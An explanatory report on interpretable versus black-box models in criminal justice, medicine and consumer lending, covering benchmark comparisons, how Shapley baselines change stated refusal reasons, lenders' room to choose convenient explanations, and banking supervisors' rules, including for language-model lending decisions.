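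COMPAS is also an unusual black box, because experts designed it and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. So the comparison is good evidence that the courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy or the long questionnaire, but weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones.

The rule list makes some objections easy to raise. For example, a defence lawyer can see that it predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record. The rule lists still show the racial disparity that ProPublica reported in COMPAS, wrongly predicting a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history may explain this, because black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People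 can see that the rule list uses those features, though they may still disagree about whether a court should use them.

### Additive models and the asthma case

A *generalised additive model* takes the weighted sum and replaces each weight with a curve:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in current job)

An applicant's score is the sum of the values read off each curve. Suppose the debt curve falls by one point per £1,000 up to £10,000 and is flat after that. An applicant gets 9 points for income, −10 for a debt of £12,000 and 0.5 for time in the job, so the total is −0.5 and the lender refuses the loan. The debt curve shows that repaying £2,000 would not change the score, but repaying £2,500 would raise it to 0, which is enough to get the loan.

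*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes an extension that adds terms for pairs of features. Without such terms, the effect of debt on the score can't depend on income. The most common modern version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). *FlagGAM* (2026) explains that EBMs learn their curves with boosted trees. These are small decision trees added one after another, each reducing the remaining errors.

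The best-known example of what such a model can reveal comes from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Their additive model, which predicted which pneumonia patients would die, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The likely reason, according to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), is that patients with a history of asthma get treatment earlier and more intensively. More test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, and using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered people with asthma.

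The readable additive model was no less accurate here than the opaque models. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports each model's *AUC* for 14,199 pneumonia patients, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The additive model scored 0.853, boosted trees 0.850 and a random forest 0.845. The additive model's curve for age also had oddities. Risk jumped between ages 86 and 87, and patients over 100 appeared safer than patients 20 years younger.

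A SHAP summary of a black box might also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But in the additive model, the asthma term is part of the actual calculation, so a doctor can set it to zero and know exactly what has changed. Someone with some medical knowledge still has to look at the curves. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, laypeople who saw a model's formula were often worse at correcting its mistakes.

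In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes, the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin writes that interpretable models performed no differently from black boxes on FICO's data, but gives no scores.

### Images, long lists and secrets

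Rudin's third step covers only structured data. A photograph has no column for "whiskers", and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless. The same goes for sound, and largely for text. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models can't adequately model many interesting problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

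For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These similarities determine the answer, and Rudin reports that the networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But a neural network still computes the similarity, so a person can see which two heads it matched but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or background.

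Even on structured data, a model can be too long to read. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* counts only "short" rule lists as transparent. Someone who reaches the fortieth rule of a list needs to know that the first 39 didn't apply. Rudin suggests a different form, in which any one of many separate conditions is enough for a refusal. A refused applicant could then read only the condition they met, such as having a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts, but the validator would still have to read all the hundreds of conditions.

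Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer black boxes. Nobody could charge much for the four-line model above, and Rudin thinks only policy can solve this problem. One of her proposals would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

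Some defenders of secrecy argue that it stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that in a well-designed system, improving your score should mean becoming a better borrower. This holds for paying off debt, but less so for features that merely correlate with repayment. A lender that relies on those features would lose accuracy once applicants learned about them.

### What recent comparisons found

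Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability.

Larger benchmarks do show a gap. *TabArena* (2025) gives methods chess-style ratings based on how often they beat one another across many data sets. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), which uses the same system, a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average.

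| Method, tuned and combined | Rating | Best method's error was lower by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of data sets, and the EBM should beat the linear model on about 90%. So allowing curves recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy lost with a linear model. Black-box models have also kept improving. In the November 2026 results for 38 classification data sets in *TabAbax* (2026), the EBM had an average rank of 65 among 99 entries, and the best method's error was 16.4% lower.

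A bank that wants an interpretable model would still have to try several. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably ahead at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as default. The methods that search for the simplest possible model took much longer to train.

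The most direct evidence on lending comes from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 performed best. It is a *foundation model*, already trained on a vast number of other tables, many of them artificial, and it makes predictions using the lender's records as examples. Its average AUC was 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees. This means that in 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, TabPFN-3 would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 14 more pairs than CatBoost would.

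Logistic regression, the traditional interpretable model in banking, did not perform significantly differently from CatBoost in a comparison of four leading methods on 14 data sets. But that is too few data sets to detect modest differences, and another experiment by the same team suggests that the difference can be large. On six large data sets, adjusted so that 15% of borrowers defaulted, logistic regression scored 0.716 and CatBoost 0.770. When the team reduced the default rate to 0.25%, logistic regression scored slightly higher, 0.689 to 0.683.

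Logistic regression also came closest to the actual default rate, which matters to a supervisor. Its average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of that rate, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by 1.4 points on average. A bank can correct this bias afterwards, but explaining the foundation model is harder because each prediction depends on both the bank's records and what the model learned from other tables. Baesens and colleagues want validators to be able to distinguish these two influences. The team didn't test an additive model such as an EBM, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap one would close.

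### Where the argument holds

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest where the features have clear meanings, the outcome is hard to predict, and a mistake seriously harms someone who may want to contest it. Predicting rearrest fits this description well. A four-line model predicted rearrest as well as the alternatives did, and a court would need a very good reason to use a score that the defendant can't examine.

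It also holds for many medical risk scores based on patient records, particularly when doctors can check the curves, as in the pneumonia case. *Transparent AI* (2025) likewise considers interpretable models especially important in medicine, and accepts monitored black boxes for lower-risk uses such as targeted advertising.

The choice is less clear in consumer lending. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* says that EBMs and similar models appear to break the trade-off for credit data. The newer benchmarks suggest that a small trade-off remains, and a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a large lender. It can also benefit applicants, if the better model approves people who would repay but whom the simpler one refuses. Rudin's weaker proposal seems right for this case. Under it, a lender that wants to use a black box would first build a good additive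 model, measure the difference on its own borrowers and show the result to its supervisor. If the difference were 14 pairs in 1,000, the supervisor could ask whether that justified giving applicants reasons that only approximate the model.

The argument for interpretable models is little help with X-rays, recorded speech or free text, where the most accurate models are neural networks and nobody has an equally accurate model that a person can follow from input to output. It also doesn't help when a company keeps a simple model secret.

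## How far explanation methods meet regulators' needs

Lenders will keep using models that nobody can interpret, and those models must still meet the three legal demands: reasons that an applicant can contest, evidence that the model is sound, and evidence that it does not discriminate. In 2019 Samek and Müller said little about how explanations would help meet such demands. They expected a regulator such as the FDA to want aggregated patterns more than single heatmaps, and they named certification and legal use as possible purposes of an explanation, but they left the details to future work.

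### Matching methods to the three demands

No method answers all three demands. This table pairs each one with the methods that come closest.

| Demand | Closest methods | What they can show | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons to contest | Counterfactuals; Shapley values with a stated baseline | A change that would have reversed the decision; how the applicant differs from a comparison group | Which of several correct reasons to give; whether the criterion is fair |
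| A sound model | Outcomes analysis, with global explanations | Whether predictions come true; which patterns the model relies on | Cues that nobody suspects; behaviour in new conditions |
| No discrimination | Comparing outcomes across groups; changing one feature and rerunning the model | The size of a gap; whether the model responds to that feature | Why the gap exists and whether it is lawful |

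A counterfactual such as "another £2,000 of income would have been enough" helps an applicant who wants to know what to change, but is less useful to one who suspects a mistake. If the lender's file contains someone else's debt, the nearest counterfactual may involve only income, and the applicant will have no reason to check the debt. A list of the main factors is better for finding mistakes, so a good refusal letter would probably contain both. Neither shows whether it is right to count a factor such as a short time in a job against applicants.

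Outcomes analysis is the best evidence of a model's soundness, but it arrives late, because borrowers can take years to default, and it covers only the conditions in which the bank has already lent. A global explanation can reveal a possible problem earlier, as the additive model did when it showed doctors that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. US bank supervisors give explanations roughly this role in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They suggest that for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. They don't name any measures or say how faithful a measure must be to the model.

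Explanations help least with discrimination, because no single refusal letter shows a gap between groups, which appears only when someone compares outcomes. American credit rules now give lenders less reason to make that comparison. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if the lender did not intend them. The regulation still forbids lenders to treat people differently because of a characteristic such as race, and lenders must still give reasons for refusals.

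### One refusal, two chief reasons

The first demand looks the easiest to meet, but even a very simple model can give more than one correct answer. Suppose a lender uses this formula:

score = 2 × income + 3 × years of credit history

Income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone who scores 24 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and four years of history, written (3, 4), scores 6 + 12 = 18, so the lender refuses the application.

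The average applicant is (5, 5). Each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the applicant's difference from that baseline, so income contributes 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 and history contributes 3 × (4 − 5) = −3. Income is therefore the main reason for the refusal. If the baseline is instead the average approved applicant, (5, 7), income still contributes −4 but history contributes 3 × (4 − 7) = −9, so history becomes the main reason.

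| Baseline | Its score | Income | History | Chief reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average applicant (5, 5) | 25 | −4 | −3 | Income |
| Average approved applicant (5, 7) | 31 | −4 | −9 | History |
| Someone who just passed, with a higher income (6, 4) | 24 | −6 | 0 | Income |
| Someone who just passed, with a longer history (3, 6) | 24 | 0 | −6 | History |

Each row is correct, and the lender chooses the row.

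American law narrows the choice of comparison a little. The official commentary on refusal notices, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts comparisons with all applicants or with those who only just passed, as well as any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either. A lender that used the average of everyone it approved as its comparison would have to rely on that last provision.

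Banks have considered other baselines. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair and colleagues (2022) described a method for choosing refusal reasons that they had developed at the American bank Wells Fargo. They reported that lenders commonly compare applicants with someone who has the best, or nearly the best, value on every feature. They thought a percentile such as the median more reasonable, but added that "any reference point will work". The arithmetic does work with any reference point, which is a problem because it gives lenders no basis for choosing one.

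Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the pass mark. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so it should compare the applicant with the standard they missed. These notices are also meant to help people qualify next time, and a comparison with an excellent borrower would direct them to shortcomings they don't need to fix.

This seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the last two rows of the table have opposite answers even though both describe people exactly at the pass mark. Averaging over everyone near the mark removes some of the arbitrariness, but someone must still decide who counts as near. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that even recalibrating the score can change who is included.

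Nair and colleagues also discuss using the point on the pass line closest to the applicant. In this example, if one unit of income counts as the same distance as one year of history, that point is about (3.9, 5.4), and the contributions are about −1.8 for income and −4.2 for history. But the ratio between the contributions is 4 to 9 for every applicant, because it is the ratio of the squared weights. The lender would therefore give history as the chief reason for every refusal, even to someone with a long history and no income.

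With more complicated models, the lender must also decide how to treat features that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either feature in the pair would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the use of credit limits wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

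Ranking features by changing one at a time would fix this case but, like occlusion, would miss a penalty that either of two problems could trigger on its own. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against using the Shapley ranking here, but does not determine which rule should replace it.

Even with an interpretable model like the formula at the start of this example, asking for the "principal" reason is ambiguous when several factors contributed. An applicant who has the formula can work out every row of the table, but with a black box the applicant has only the letter, which shows the row the lender picked.

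### When the lender prefers one answer

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) builds a general argument on this freedom to choose. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer looking for bugs, the developer wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank refusing a loan, the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest. It can do this without lying, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision and the bank can choose among many plausible ones.

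They list four things that the bank controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the data that serve as the baseline. On a German credit data set with 20 features, they could find more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Settings matter too, as with the width of the neighbourhood in LIME. (Researchers have also shown that a provider can make explanations misleading on purpose.)

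To illustrate the effect of the baseline, Bordt and colleagues constructed a data set with two groups of people. When they compared a member of one group with that group alone instead of with everyone, almost all the attribution moved from one feature to the other. The lender above could get a similar result. Suppose the applicant is a recent immigrant, and immigrants who apply average (5, 3). Against that baseline, income contributes −4 and history +3. In its letter, the lender could truthfully present the applicant's credit history as a strength, although the formula marks down immigrants as a group for having short histories.

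A regulator could fix the method in advance by requiring Shapley values, a particular baseline and a particular way of grouping features. The lender could then no longer pick the most convenient reason for each applicant, but Bordt and colleagues argue that the lender could still pick the model. They trained a linear model and a random forest to predict whether diabetes would progress. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression.

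This objection is weaker than the one about baselines. If two models calculate differently, faithful explanations of them should differ, and a lender that chooses its model before it meets the applicants can't tailor the reasons to one person. It could still choose a model whose explanations rarely include an embarrassing factor, but it would have to use that model for everyone and accept its errors. Prescribing the explanation method and baseline would therefore remove much of the lender's discretion, even if the baseline were somewhat arbitrary.

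Another response is to give examiners access to the model. Bordt and colleagues think this makes the bank's explanations redundant. Examiners must be able to submit cases and see the results to check whether an explanation reflects the model, but that same access lets them test directly for discrimination or other problems, using data they choose. With the source code and training data as well, they could do more, though examining a large system would take a lot of people and money.

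Bordt and colleagues are right that an examiner shouldn't rely on the bank's account. But the examiner still has to choose what to test, since even twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. The explanations in earlier sections were most useful when they suggested a specific test, such as pasting the source tag onto a picture of a car. An examiner who runs an explanation method independently is in a cooperative setting, with nothing to gain from a flattering answer. Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs them. Their argument therefore counts against explanations that an interested party selects, and much less against the methods themselves.

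Access for an examiner also doesn't replace the lender's letter to the applicant. An authority or court looks at a case only after someone complains, and the applicant has to decide whether to complain based on what the lender discloses. Before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Bordt and colleagues could still write that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation. That right now exists for automated decisions, so European courts will have to judge whether explanations like these are good enough.

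The applicant could also choose the baseline. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, comparing her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The size of the loan she wanted slightly helped her application, although it was above the group's average. Its length, about twice the average, hurt her application a good deal. If she can't accept a shorter loan, she can ask for a comparison with successful applicants who had longer ones, and continue until she finds a change she can make.

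This takes the choice away from the lender, and it would suit someone planning a new application. It is less useful for detecting discrimination, because a comparison with people of the same background hides any disadvantage they all share, as with the immigrants above. The lender would also have to provide the data, or a tool for querying it, which few lenders would do unless the law required it.

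Finally, a regulator could insist on an interpretable model, as Rudin proposes. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, but they knew of no research on them in adversarial settings. The two-feature formula suggests that the baseline problem remains, though if the lender has to publish the formula, it can no longer hide the alternatives.

### Rules that press hardest on the least explainable models

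Bank supervisors have a different worry, which is that strict demands for explanation could stop banks from using better models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take this up in their September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute. They list five limitations of explanation techniques:

- An explanation may not reflect the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
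- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The paper gives no measurements of how often these failures occur, but tests that earlier sections describe support most of the list.

Model risk rules require banks to rate each model by its risk and to check the riskier ones more often and more thoroughly. Complexity and importance both raise the rating, so a neural network that decides on loans will probably be in the top class. Banks therefore face the strictest demand to understand the models that are hardest to understand, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. Asking for more evidence where more can go wrong is reasonable, but if no available method can supply that evidence, the requirement effectively bans these models without anyone having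 openly decided to ban them.

Models bought from suppliers make it harder to meet regulators' needs. They are the reason half the respondents to the 2024 British survey only partly understood their AI. National authorities differ on what a bank should do about such models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. In the United States, the 2011 guidance let banks rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept the principle that a bank should understand its suppliers' models, but acknowledged that it may never see the code or data.

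Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors recognise the trade-off between performance and explainability. A developer would first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of conditions, which is close to Rudin's weaker proposal. Supervisors could then waive part of the explainability standard if the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and its shortfall in explainability is limited, provided they take into account how risky its use is.

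In return, the bank would need safeguards, including continuous monitoring, stricter control of data, human oversight and frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results. Outsiders would run some of these tests. *Circuit breakers* would stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. Where a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

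Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a higher *output floor*, a limit on how far the bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Either measure would limit the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to understand it.

The proposal is sensible for the second demand, soundness, because each safeguard can catch a failing model. It is still unclear how much better a model has to be. But the safeguards don't help a refused applicant. Even with a waiver from its supervisor, the bank would still have duties under the GDPR or Regulation B, so it would need a way to produce accurate reasons.

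### Tools and guidance for supervisors

An authority that accepts Bordt and colleagues' argument needs its own tools for examining models. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is trying to build some. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that the hub's Hong Kong centre is developing with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Supervisors would use it to see which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to each. They could also check whether a bank treats similar customers alike and how robust its model is.

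Noor would let the supervisor, not the bank, choose the method and the baseline. It would not set standards, and banks would remain responsible for explaining their models. The hub announced the project in August 2025 and lists it as ongoing, without any results, so nobody can yet say whether it helps supervisors find problems they would otherwise miss.

Supervisors have been slower to say what a good explanation is. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) suggested that authorities tell banks and insurers which qualities to look for in an explanation technique and how to assess whether it works. The American guidance of 2026 covers neither. Even a short instruction, such as to report the baseline with every set of Shapley values, would help a validator or examiner more than a general call for transparency.

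### When the model is a language model

Most of the methods in the table assume a model that turns a fixed list of features into a score. A bank could instead give a large language model the application form, bank statements and a letter from the employer, and ask whether to lend. Crisanto and colleagues found in 2024 that financial firms still made limited use of generative AI for high-risk activities. If firms begin to use it more for these activities, all three demands will become harder to meet, some more than others.

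Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same application can get different answers. Suppose a model approves an application in 40 runs out of 100, and in 60 out of 100 when the income is £2,000 higher. If the bank tells the applicant that another £2,000 would have been enough, that is only partly true, and the applicant might have done as well by submitting the same application again. The bank can remove most of this randomness by having the model always pick the most likely word. Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because there is no obvious "average" bank statement or employer's letter to compare with the applicant's.

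A language model can also write the reasons for its own decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these reasons may look like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. A bank could treat the written reason as a hypothesis and test it. If the stated reason is a missed payment, the bank can delete that payment from the file, rerun the model several times, and see whether the decision changes. Without such a test, there is no more reason to believe the written reason than the placebo explanations in the diet app.

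Researchers can see only part of what happens inside language models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that traces some of the intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A bank that rents a model over the internet normally can't do even this much tracing. It also may never learn what data the supplier used for training, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't expect this to change soon.

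Outcomes analysis still works if the model gives a decision or a probability that the bank can later compare with repayments. But suppliers update their models, and good past predictions are weaker evidence about a newly released version. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model under current rules. Tests for discrimination carry over best, because an examiner can compare approvals across groups, or change only the applicant's name and see whether the answer changes, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

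Supervisors disagree about how to regulate these systems. The American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance and told banks to let their own risk management determine the controls. By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms published a toolkit in March 2026 that covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). On 7 October 2026, the authority adopted guidelines that apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later.
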